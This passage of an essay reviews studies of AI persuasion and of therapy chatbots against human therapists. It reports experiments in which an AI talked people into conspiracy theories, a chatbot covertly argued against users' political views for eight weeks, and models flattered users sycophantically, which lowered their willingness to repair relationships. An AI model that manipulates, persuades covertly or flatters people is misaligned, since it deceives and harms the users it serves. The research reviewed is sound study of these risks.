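Conspiracy theories often matter to people in a way that policy questions and trivia seldom do, and many psychologists had assumed that believers were more or less immune to evidence. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that a short conversation with an AI substantially reduced people's belief in these theories, and that the effect was still there two months later. Participants described a theory they believed and their reasons for it, and the AI then argued against those reasons.

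The same researchers have since tried to find out what makes this work. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two experiments with 2,193 Americans who rated their confidence in their chosen theory at around 81 out of 100. The standard conversation lowered it by 10.9 points in one experiment and 14.6 in the other. In the second, a chat about an unrelated topic lowered it by 1.4. Nearly a quarter of the believers who talked with the AI in that experiment came to think the theory was probably false.

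The researchers then removed possible causes one at a time. The effect did not detectably change when they told participants that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the conversation as a debate, or asked the AI only to inform. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy, and the effect fell by only 3.8 points. Across conversations, greater use of evidence was associated with larger changes in belief, but greater use of rapport was not.

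The results so far fit the claim-density account, with one exception. When the AI kept its replies short, it made about 18 claims per conversation instead of 26 and was no less effective. At the rate found in *Levers*, making eight fewer claims should have reduced the effect by about 2.6 points, but the estimate in *Just the Facts* is compatible with a reduction of at most 1.5. The studies covered different topics in different countries, so the two figures need not agree. Still, Costello and colleagues may be right that persuasion depends on finding the right piece of evidence. Someone who takes the flag's apparent waving as evidence that the moon landing was faked needs to hear about the rod that held the flag up, and a long list of other facts may add little.

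These experiments had no human persuaders, so they cannot show that AI is better at this than people. The researchers suggest that humans might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence, but hardly anyone could do that for whatever theory a stranger brings up.

AI may still help when the facts aren't known, as when Martin wonders what his colleagues think of him. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They invited people who held conspiracy theories about the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 to talk with an AI 3 to 11 days after the shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman. They did the same after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Belief fell by about 7 points in each case compared with a control conversation,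 and by 5.6 and 6.5 points compared with reading a list of the known facts.

When discussing the Trump shooting, the AI relied less on evidence than it does with older theories. It asked more open questions and more often urged caution while so little was known. A cognitive therapist would recognise both techniques. The experiment doesn't show that they caused the change in belief, and the change was smaller than for well-documented theories. But the result suggests that a chatbot can weaken a belief even when it has few facts to use. It is unclear whether the conversations made people more sceptical in general. After a second attempt on Trump's life two months later, people who had talked with the AI were less inclined to suspect that the truth would stay hidden. The conversations in the Kirk experiment had no such effect on beliefs about another shooting.

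*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found that AI could also talk people into conspiracy theories. Instructing the AI to provide only accurate information greatly weakened this effect, and one recent model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to take part.

### The meta-analysis that found no difference

However, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) found no clear overall difference between AI and humans. It pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference was *g* = 0.02 in AI's favour, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.09. The individual results varied much more than chance would explain, so the average hides some comparisons in which AI was more persuasive and others in which it was less.

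Defenders of AI's superiority can reply that the review is out of date. Its search ended in May 2025, and the models it covers range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to the review's table, seven of the 12 estimates also come from single messages that participants could read but not answer. An AI that writes one short message can't use its speed or respond to objections.

The review's analyses only partly support this reply. Taken separately, neither the type of model nor the format made a significant difference. When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, single messages did worse than conversations by about half a standard deviation. But in the same analysis GPT-3 models did better than GPT-4 models, and Claude 3 models did worse than GPT-4, which is the opposite of what we would expect if older models were holding the results down. None of this is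 strong evidence. The researchers warn that the combined analysis estimates six quantities from only 12 data points, and the paper counts seven single-message estimates in one place and eight in another.

A better reason to discount the average is that few of the human persuaders could respond to the people they were trying to persuade. Of the five estimates from conversations, two are from the experiments in which Chen and colleagues compared a chatbot with videos. A live human argued with someone in the other three. One of these is from an earlier version of the quiz study and two are from a study of debates with GPT-4, and neither study used professional persuaders. The review is good evidence that AI-written messages were about as persuasive as human ones up to early 2025, but it provides little evidence about live experts.

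Newer comparisons have also been more favourable to AI. When Chen and colleagues repeated their work in August 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, conversations with the models raised support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. They had found no such advantage for AI in earlier experiments with older models. The videos were not all the same, so the models may not explain the whole difference, but they probably explain most of it.

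The experiments with debaters and canvassers used even newer models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4.20, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus (4.1 and 4.6). Most of these have successors too, and by December 2026 the leading public models were Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. These are unlikely to be worse at persuading people when told to try, but they are not necessarily much better. In *Levers*, ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A developer's choices about how a model should behave may therefore matter more than its size.

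### Outside the paid conversation

In nearly all of these studies, researchers paid people to have a conversation meant to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion without that arrangement. They built a general-purpose chatbot, which 3,160 Americans used for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, some participants' version covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted into the conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single openly persuasive conversation at the end, with a different group, shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations.

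One reason was that the subject seldom came up, and four in ten participants never saw it mentioned. That obstacle would be smaller in therapy, because a client arrives wanting to talk about the problem. But some participants' habits gave the chatbot more openings to raise the subject. Over two months, they saw more than twice as many of its passing arguments as the participants who gave it the fewest openings, and they were no more persuaded. Participants also noticed the remarks. They rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

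## The view that therapy chatbots do about as well as therapists

AI's success against debaters and canvassers is relevant to therapy only if persuasion is a general skill. Some supporters of therapy chatbots avoid that assumption by arguing from patients' symptoms. They reason that if people who use a chatbot recover from depression and anxiety about as well as people who see a therapist, the chatbot is about as good at providing what most patients come for, regardless of how it works.

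This view is at least plausible if, as Jerome Frank argued, therapies work mostly through what they have in common, since a chatbot might be able to provide much of that. The best-known evidence comes from randomised trials of two chatbots, Therabot and Kai. Therabot did much better than a waiting list, and Kai did at least as well as group therapy, although each group had about 20 people.

### Therabot had no therapist to beat

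Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and their colleagues at Dartmouth College published the Therabot trial in March 2025. According to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025), they thought existing companion chatbots held people's attention well, but that nobody had trained them to treat clinical symptoms or tested whether they could. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, a review of the trial, reports that Therabot took more than 100,000 hours of work to develop. Its makers trained a language model on therapy dialogues that experts had selected.

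The trial included 210 adults with significant symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. For four weeks, 106 had Therabot on their phones, with a daily prompt to use it, while the other 104 were on a waiting list. Depression scores on the PHQ-9 fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list, a difference of 3.5. Anxiety improved by 0.84 standard deviations more with Therabot, and concerns about weight by 0.82. These effects are large, but the estimates are imprecise, and the true effect on anxiety could plausibly be anywhere between 0.38 and 1.30 standard deviations.

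Participants could still use Therabot for another four weeks but received no prompts, and after that period the difference in depression scores was 3.7 points. In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, Jacobson calls the results comparable to what patients get from "gold-standard cognitive therapy" with outpatient providers.

No therapist took part in the trial, so the comparison with therapists relies on the results of other studies. Dartmouth announced that symptoms fell by 51% among people with depression. But by the eighth week, scores had fallen by 4.2 points among people on the waiting list, compared with 7.9 among Therabot users, so more than half of the improvement would probably have happened without Therabot.

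The patients in those studies may also have differed from Therabot's participants, who had volunteered to try an AI therapist and were unusually well educated. About 27% of them were already receiving other treatment. Everyone knew whether they had the chatbot, and people disappointed to be put on the waiting list may have rated their symptoms as worse.

Therabot also had help from staff, who checked its replies after it had sent them and contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate. Users sent an average of 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. Heinz said that no generative AI was ready to treat patients entirely on its own.

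The trial is good evidence that a chatbot can help people with clinical symptoms much more than waiting does.

### Kai against group therapy

The Kai trial did include therapists. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to 12 weeks of Kai, group therapy or a waiting list.

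Kai works inside WhatsApp or iMessage. Students could talk to it freely at any time, and it also offered breathing exercises, CBT exercises, morning and evening check-ins and weekly progress summaries. The therapy groups met for 90 minutes a week with a licensed clinical psychologist, who taught many of the same techniques and left time for open discussion. The study excluded students with severe psychiatric conditions and those already in therapy.

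The students who used Kai did better on anxiety than those in group therapy, by 2.17 points on the GAD-7 (interval 1.67 to 2.67), and better than those on the waiting list, by 2.15 points. On depression, they did better than the waiting list by 1.99 points on the PHQ-9 but had no clear advantage over group therapy. Their well-being also improved the most. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

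In July 2026 the same team published another paper on the same trial, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health outcomes*, in the journal *npj Digital Medicine*. It covers 977 students, 18 fewer than the April paper, and reports very similar results. Because it doesn't cite the April paper or explain the difference in numbers, readers could easily mistake it for a successful replication. Its registration number leads to ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), a registry entry that lists 995 participants and links to the April paper. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also count the two papers as one study in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a meta-analysis of trials in students.

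The July paper is still useful, because it gives the average scores before and after treatment:

| Group | Anxiety before | Anxiety after | Depression before | Depression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | 7.64 | 6.72 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | 8.15 | 7.88 |
| Waiting list | 7.50 | 8.66 | 7.91 | 8.90 |

Anxiety fell by only 0.9 points among Kai's users. It rose by about 1.2 points both in group therapy and on the waiting list, and this rise accounts for more than half of Kai's advantage. Keeping people's anxiety steady when it would otherwise rise is still worthwhile. But group therapy had no measurable benefit for anxiety over the waiting list in this trial, so the result provides very little evidence about how Kai would compare with therapy that works.

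The depression result is less striking but better supports the view that chatbots match therapists, because here group therapy did help. Its effect was modest, at 1.25 points compared with the waiting list. In the July paper, Kai did 0.65 points better than group therapy, with an interval from 0.01 to 1.30. Shoshani and colleagues do not count this as a significant advantage, because they set a stricter threshold to allow for testing five outcomes. Even so, Kai would pass a non-inferiority test with any margin, because the whole interval favours Kai.

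### How good was the group therapy?

A skilled therapist working with one client might have done much better than these groups did. In a group of 20, an equal share of a 90-minute session would give each student four and a half minutes to talk, even if the psychologist said nothing.

The total hours were similar. Students attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, or about 15 hours of therapy. Kai's users spent about 82 minutes a week with it, or 16 hours over the 12 weeks, though this is a rough estimate that seems to assume they wrote 20 words a minute. But all of the time with Kai concerned the student's own problems, and students could use it when they felt anxious. Shoshani and colleagues acknowledge that easier access and more personal treatment may explain part of the difference. The trial compares a personal service with a class as much as it compares AI with a human. The registration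 also describes a planned second experiment against individual counselling, which would be a harder test.

Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company behind the chatbot. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* (2026), she said she would interpret the anxiety result cautiously. The trial took place during a long period of stress in Israel, and she suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students in those conditions. She would not describe Kai as "better than therapy", and thought that being available at any hour might matter a great deal for anxiety. The April paper likewise describes Kai mainly as an addition to other care or an early intervention, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*.

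Her explanation is reasonable. All three groups lived through the same stressful events, so the comparison is still fair. But the result is harder to apply to calmer places, where people on the waiting list might have improved without treatment.

Her post at Kai.ai is a reason to treat the trial with caution, but not to dismiss it. An assistant with no ties to the company carried out the random assignment, and the analysts did not know which students had which treatment. But the students knew which treatment they had, and they rated all the outcomes themselves.

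The trial's registration is a smaller problem. The July paper calls the trial pre-registered, but says data collection began on 10 April 2025, about a month before the registration date of 12 May. The registration also lists substance use as a main outcome, and the April paper's abstract does not. Late registration gives researchers more freedom to choose which results to emphasise. That could matter for a borderline finding, but the anxiety result is far too strong to be explained by picking the best of six chance results.

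### Would the students notice?

Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times (2026) that it was unclear whether Kai's users felt less depressed or anxious, even if their scores had improved. An average fall of 0.9 points on a 21-point scale looks too small to notice.

The average may understate the benefit to those who needed it most, because most students had only mild symptoms and little room to improve. According to HCPLive, 57.9% of those who started with clinical levels of anxiety had dropped below the cutoff after 12 weeks with Kai, compared with 14.4% in group therapy and 9.8% on the waiting list. However, a student whose score fell from 10 to 9 would count as recovered without necessarily feeling any different.

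Lonely students seem to have gained the most. Those who scored high on loneliness wrote about twice as many words to Kai each week as those who scored low, and their anxiety improved more. Shoshani and colleagues suggest that lonely students benefited because they used Kai more. Students may also have written more because they were already finding Kai helpful. Anxiety also improved more among lonely students in group therapy, so part of the difference may be that lonely students respond more to any kind of support.

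Dolan (2026) reports in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that Kai's users in the trial became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. That could save a recovered student some money, or keep a student who still needs help from getting it. The finding would matter more if chatbots turned out to be worse than therapists.

### A therapy bot against plain ChatGPT

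If a chatbot's success comes from the therapy its designers built into it, a specialised bot should do better than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, with 147 English-speaking adults who were not receiving psychiatric treatment. One group had nine sessions over three weeks with ChatMind, an app that follows solution-focused therapy. It asks users what the problem is and what they hope for, then helps them find a small step towards that hope. A second group had nine conversations with ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them. A third group only filled in questionnaires.

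PHQ-9 scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT than in the questionnaire group. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second measure of depression. Even the PHQ-9 changes fell short of the roughly 3.3 points that Kuta and colleagues treat as the smallest clinically important difference.

The near-tie between the chatbots does not show that they are equal. The interval runs from a 2.6-point advantage for ChatMind to a 2.2-point advantage for ChatGPT, which is almost as large as either chatbot's effect compared with no treatment. Many people also dropped out (37% according to the paper's text, 52% according to its table). Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group, perhaps because ChatMind required a promotional code and had a more rigid format.

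Still, the trial found no sign that the specialised design helped. ChatGPT may already ask the sort of questions that a solution-focused therapist would, since its training text includes a lot about therapy. The benefit might also come from something simpler that users of both chatbots had in common, such as putting a worry into words three times a week or expecting to feel better. Most participants had a favourable attitude to AI from the start. A group that wrote in a diary for the same amount of time would have helped separate these explanations.

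### When patients also have a therapist

A chatbot could also be useful as an addition to therapy. Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2026), in *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention*, gave an app called Wysa to patients on a National Health Service waiting list for talking therapy in London. Wysa is an older kind of chatbot that uses AI to interpret what people write but offers support from a library of prepared content.

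Over 12 weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores fell by 2.62 points with Wysa and by 2.59 without it. Anxiety fell slightly less with Wysa. The term "waiting list" is misleading here, because patients in both groups had an average of nearly six therapy sessions during the trial. The comparison therefore tested whether Wysa added anything to the early part of ordinary treatment, and there was no sign that it did.

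The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Meinert and colleagues planned to recruit 480 patients but recruited only 76, partly because slow approvals cut recruitment short. Only 46 patients provided final scores. After adjustment for initial scores, the control group did an estimated 0.3 points better, with an interval from 2.8 points in Wysa's favour to 3.4 points against it. A chatbot built on a current language model might do better than Wysa.

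Newer technology doesn't always produce a clear result, though. *Anna vs. Judith*, a 2026 trial of two AI-guided phone programs for social anxiety, found no significant advantage over a waiting list at the end of treatment. One program used CBT and the other psychodynamic therapy, which looks for the causes of distress in a person's inner conflicts and relationships. Symptoms improved by 0.72 and 0.79 standard deviations respectively, but people on the waiting list also improved by 0.54, and the trial was too small to detect the remaining difference reliably. A month later, the psychodynamic program did have a significant advantage. How effective each chatbot appeared depended considerably on the people on the waiting list, who got worse in the Kai trial but improved in this one.

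### What the meta-analyses compare

Averages across many trials generally favour chatbots over control groups. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 21 studies in adolescents and young adults, found that chatbots reduced distress by 0.35 standard deviations compared with controls. A statistical test suggested that some unfavourable results might not have been published, but correcting for this barely changed the estimate.

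The averages are less consistent for particular symptoms. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, published in November 2026, found a benefit of 0.40 standard deviations for depression but practically none for anxiety (0.03, with an interval from −0.09 to 0.15). The Kai trial found almost the reverse, with the chatbot doing best on anxiety. Wartime stress might explain some of the difference, as might Kai's mix of CBT with several other methods.

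Reviewers can make the same leap as the Therabot team. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a 2026 review of earlier reviews, summarises a meta-analysis of 18 trials with 3,477 participants. It concluded that chatbots reduced depression to a degree similar to face-to-face therapy. The effect on depression was *g* = 0.26, but the control groups were mostly on a waiting list or received no treatment, usual care, or something to read.

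The research on Woebot, a CBT app with mostly prewritten replies, has a similar gap. Its first trial, in 2017, compared it with an informational e-book over two to three weeks. That was a sensible first test, but it could not show whether Woebot would match a clinician.

Shao and colleagues dealt with this problem by separating strong comparisons from weak ones. Compared with a waiting list or, in one trial, an e-book, chatbots reduced depression by an average of *g* = 0.41 and anxiety by an average of *g* = 0.44. Both averages include the Kai trial, but only its comparison with the waiting list. Each average is based on only three or four comparisons, and Shao and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low.

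They found only two trials with usable data that compared one conversational program with another. Both tested MYLO, a rule-based program that helps students think through a problem, against ELIZA, the keyword-matching program from the 1960s. MYLO had no detectable advantage. Its users had slightly more depression (*g* = 0.17) and anxiety (*g* = 0.19) afterward than ELIZA's, but the intervals range from a benefit of nearly 0.6 to a harm of more than 0.9. These trials date from 2014 and 2018, and today's chatbots can follow a conversation far better than MYLO could. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with a current chatbot to find out how much of the benefit comes from that ability and how much comes from typing worries to almost any program that replies.

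## The view that a skilled therapist does something a chatbot does not

Many therapists would say that a chatbot offers the wrong kind of help, however good its replies are. In their view, therapy works through a relationship with a person who can be hurt, disappointed or held responsible. A good therapist also notices what the client leaves unsaid and disagrees when agreement would do harm.

Yirmiya and Fonagy's *Mentalizing Without a Mind* (2025) sets out a detailed version of this argument. It starts from "epistemic trust", the willingness to learn from what another person says. People who have been treated badly often withhold this trust. They relax when someone understands their account of their life and seems to care about it. What they then learn in therapy can change how they deal with everyone else.

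Yirmiya and Fonagy argue that a chatbot cannot earn the same trust because a therapist gives up finite time and mental energy to understand a client. A chatbot may name the client's feeling correctly, but its reply involves no effort or commitment. A Quartz journalist pointed out in July 2026 that the chatbots that outscored doctors on empathy wrote single replies, and never had to follow up, build trust over weeks or tell a patient something unwelcome.

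If commitment matters this much, clients should trust chatbots less, and people do rate a reply as less attuned when they believe an AI wrote it. But Yirmiya and Fonagy also warn that some vulnerable users will trust chatbots too much. If they are right, a chatbot can change people without being committed to them, and its lack of commitment would be a reason for clients to be careful rather than a reason to expect no effect.

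### Does a better relationship cause a better outcome?

The main evidence for this view comes from research on the therapeutic alliance, the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. Clients often rate the alliance themselves, on items such as "We agree on what is important for me to work on". Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, combined 295 studies covering more than 30,000 patients. The correlation between alliance and outcome was 0.278 in face-to-face therapy and 0.275 in 23 studies of therapy over the internet.

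A correlation of 0.278 means that clients whose alliance is one standard deviation above average tend to have outcomes 0.278 standard deviations above average. Alliance is associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.278 squared). Flückiger and colleagues also express the correlation as *d* = 0.58, but this is not comparable with the *d* from a randomised trial, because nobody assigned clients to good or bad relationships.

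It is uncertain whether a good alliance between therapist and client causes the client to improve. A client who is already recovering may like her therapist more as a result. Someone who trusts people easily may get on well with a therapist and also have friends who help. A good treatment plan might produce both the improvement and the alliance.

Researchers can rule out some of this by following the same patients from week to week. *Learning a Practical Psychotherapeutic Skill in Higher Education in Sweden*, a paper on how to teach the alliance, cites an analysis of the first seven sessions in which better alliance and milder symptoms seemed to reinforce each other. Comparing each patient with themselves over time removes the effect of a trusting personality, but not of temporary influences such as a good week at work. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which differences between therapists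 in their average alliance mattered more than differences among one therapist's patients. If patients' personalities explained the whole correlation, it should be just as clear among one therapist's patients. So the alliance probably helps, though perhaps by less than the correlation suggests.

### Chatbot users report an alliance too

Therabot's users rated their alliance with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*. Older chatbots did less well. The review *Telepsychiatry and Artificial Intelligence* gives bots such as Woebot an average of 3.03 on a common alliance questionnaire, roughly the middle of its five-point scale. *Mental health apps work best when you feel emotionally close* (Welstead, 2025) describes feedback from 4,000 users of one app, who reported more benefit when they felt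 close to the chatbot. Here too, users may have felt close to the chatbot because they had already benefited from it.

A Swedish trial provides a better test because it randomly assigned who wrote to each patient. Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, gave 176 adults a nine-week online course with weekly written feedback on their homework. Human therapists wrote the feedback for half of them. A language model wrote it for the other half, and a psychologist checked each of the model's messages before sending it. Alliance rose in both groups, with no detectable difference between them. A stronger alliance also predicted fewer symptoms in the next phase of treatment, while symptoms did not predict later alliance. This is consistent with alliance helping people recover, but the effect was small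 and, as Hlynsson and colleagues acknowledge, would not be statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests they ran.

The questionnaires measured only the client's impression, so the correlation of 0.278 is evidence that the impression matters. It can't show that the therapist's actual concern matters as well. Someone who holds the relationship view can reply that a patient who believes a chatbot is "genuinely concerned for my welfare" is mistaken, and that may be true. But to show that actual concern makes a difference, researchers would need to find that, among clients who felt equally well understood, those who saw a therapist improved more than those who used a chatbot.

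### What the client leaves unsaid

Flückiger and colleagues reproduce part of a fifth session with a man who was meant to keep a diary of his worries. He called it silly and hard work. Then he said he had been a "wild dog" before he married, and was afraid of what would happen if he looked honestly at that side of himself. The therapist paused for ten seconds and asked whether the man's wife was reading the diary. The man had thought of discussing it with her but wasn't sure he should.

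This is a good example of what therapists mean by noticing. But the clue was in the man's words, so a chatbot might have asked the same question. It would have more trouble recognising that a client who types "fine" is close to tears.

Some of a therapist's skill does seem to lie in words alone. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments*, used a language model to score transcripts of 1,573 sessions with 37 clients. Clients revealed slightly more about themselves just after the therapist had shown empathy or asked an exploratory question (a standardised coefficient of 0.086 for each). Rapport in the previous session was not associated with how much they revealed. This counts somewhat against the idea that clients open up mainly because of a bond built over months, though the sample is small and getting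 people to talk is only part of therapy.

### How much better a top therapist is

If skilled therapists have a special ability, some should have more of it than others. The therapist effect is the share of the variation in patients' outcomes that is due to which therapist they saw. *The Relationship Between Therapist Effects and Therapy Delivery Factors* (Saxon, Firth and Barkham, 2016) covers 4,034 depressed patients of 61 CBT therapists and counsellors in one British city. It estimates the therapist effect at 5.8%, after adjusting for differences between patients such as severity and employment.

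We can convert this into points on the PHQ-9. Saxon and colleagues estimated the variance between therapists at 2.117, which gives a standard deviation of about 1.46 points. A therapist who outperforms 95% of colleagues is 1.645 standard deviations above average, so

extra improvement = 1.645 × 1.46 ≈ 2.4 points

In their model, a typical client improves by 7.8 points with an average therapist and by about 10.2 with the top therapist. Improvement varies much more than that among clients of the same therapist, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. If we picked one client of each of these two therapists at random, the top therapist's client would have improved more about 61% of the time.

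Other studies estimate different therapist effects. *Effects of the therapist's statements on the patient's outcome*, a systematic review, cites estimates of 5% from a meta-analysis of 45 studies, and 8% and 17% from individual analyses. *Routine Online Psychological Therapy in an Insurance-Based Care Setting*, an evaluation of a service with 91 therapists, found an effect of only 1.5% for depression. The table shows what each estimate would mean if outcomes varied as much overall as in Saxon and colleagues' data.

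| Therapist effect | Lead of a therapist at the 95th percentile over an average one |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | 1.2 PHQ-9 points |
| 5% | 2.2 points |
| 5.8% | 2.4 points |
| 8% | 2.8 points |
| 17% | 4.1 points |

Saxon and colleagues identified eight therapists who were significantly better than average. Their clients improved by 9.9 points and 64% recovered, compared with 6.8 points and 46% for the 43 therapists in the middle. If therapists' effects followed a bell curve with the variance above, the best eight of 61 would be about 2.4 points ahead of the average. Luck or easier clients probably account for the rest of the 3.1-point gap.

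If "skilled" means better than average, the bar is lower than the 95th percentile. On the same bell curve, the typical therapist in the better half is about 1.2 points above the average. A chatbot that matched the average therapist would therefore fall short of a skilled one by an amount that few clients would notice.

This doesn't refute the relationship view, because a therapist effect measures only how therapists differ from each other. If every therapist gives clients something that no chatbot can, it raises all their results equally and doesn't show up in those differences. The average therapist could still get far better results than the average chatbot.

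The therapist seems to matter more in some therapies than in others. *Differential between-therapist effects in more versus less standardized therapies for depression* reports that therapists accounted for 16% of the variation in patients' ratings of their own depression in psychodynamic therapy, and 6% in CBT. If that holds generally, chatbots will compete most easily in CBT, where it matters least who the therapist is.

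It is also hard to say what the best therapists do differently. In *Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care*, ratings of therapists' competence were not associated with how well their patients did.

### Professionals and trained helpers

Older research casts more doubt on the idea that professionals have a special skill. In 1979 the psychologist Joseph Durlak reviewed 42 studies that compared professionals with paraprofessionals, people who had some training as helpers but no professional qualification. He concluded that the paraprofessionals' clients did as well as the professionals' clients or better. Many of the studies had weak designs, and the helpers often had a narrow task.

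In the same year, Hans Strupp and Suzanne Hadley reported an experiment with anxious and depressed students at Vanderbilt University. Some saw experienced psychotherapists. Others saw college professors with no training in therapy, chosen for their ability to form understanding relationships. On average, the two groups of students improved about equally. Each group had only about 15 students, so the professors might have been somewhat better or worse than the therapists.

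These findings make it less likely that years of clinical training supply something a chatbot lacks. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that clients need another human being, since the professors were human too. A supporter of that claim could say that the professors succeeded because they offered a real relationship, which was all the students needed.

### Will a chatbot disagree?

Language models tend to agree with their users and flatter them, which is called sycophancy. This is partly because developers train models on people's ratings of their replies, and people like agreement. Sycophancy could do harm in therapy. If a client says that his colleagues despise him and that he should resign, a sycophantic chatbot might praise him for standing up for himself.

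Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum members had voted that all of these writers had behaved badly, but the models told the writers they were not at fault 51% of the time.

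In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. On a seven-point scale, users of the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and about 0.5 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment shows that agreement does harm compared with balanced advice, but not that people would have been better off discussing the conflict with no one.

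The effects of longer use are smaller. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week study with 1,364 Americans, most of whom discussed personal matters with a chatbot every other day. Those with a sycophantic chatbot ended up less satisfied with their real social lives than those with a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), but spent no less time with other people. In a separate study, 500 people tried three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose the sycophantic one as the one they most wanted to keep talking to, often because they felt it understood them best.

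The newest large experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), is more reassuring. In it, 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, after first saying which way they were leaning. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for that side than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had expected the chatbot to drive people further apart. A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less, but didn't push them apart.

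Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the information that comes with it. This may work less well when a user asks about a quarrel with a husband or a boss, because the chatbot can look up how shares have performed but has only the user's account of the quarrel.

There is no sign that market pressure is making models steadily more sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann found no such trend across 102 other models, and their participants liked the extra-sycophantic version less. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Anthropic then trained newer models on invented conversations of this kind, and Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic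 about half as often on relationships as its predecessor. Another Claude model did the grading, and Anthropic can't be sure that the training caused the improvement, but developers seem able to reduce sycophancy.

Cheng and colleagues' comparison does not show that therapists do better than chatbots, because its human advice came from newspaper-style columnists and popular Reddit comments. Those writers lose nothing by being blunt, whereas a therapist may lose a paying client. Disagreement also has to come at the right moment, since a client who feels lectured may just answer "Yes, but." In *CARE* (2026), researchers used a language model to estimate how clients would rate their alliance with the therapist. Challenges that clients received well were linked to a stronger estimated alliance, and supportive remarks that they received badly were linked to a weaker one. A skilled therapist is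 probably better than a chatbot at judging how a client will receive a remark, but nobody seems to have tested therapists and current chatbots on the same clients.

### Who answers for the advice

A therapist who gives reckless advice can lose her licence, and in many places she must act if a client is in danger. Tony Rousmaniere and two co-authors are concerned that language models now support millions of people without professional codes of ethics or duties to report, according to Sentio's *New Publication in The Lancet Psychiatry*. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both users and therapists rated AI answers to real questions as clearer and more supportive than therapists' answers. The users still preferred human therapists, and the therapists were reluctant to recommend AI for anything beyond general information.

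Accountability is a good reason to prefer a therapist, especially when a mistake could be serious, but it doesn't necessarily make the conversation more effective. Someone who didn't write the words can also be accountable for them. In the Swedish trial, a licensed psychologist took responsibility for every AI message and never changed any of them.

### Trials in which therapists did better

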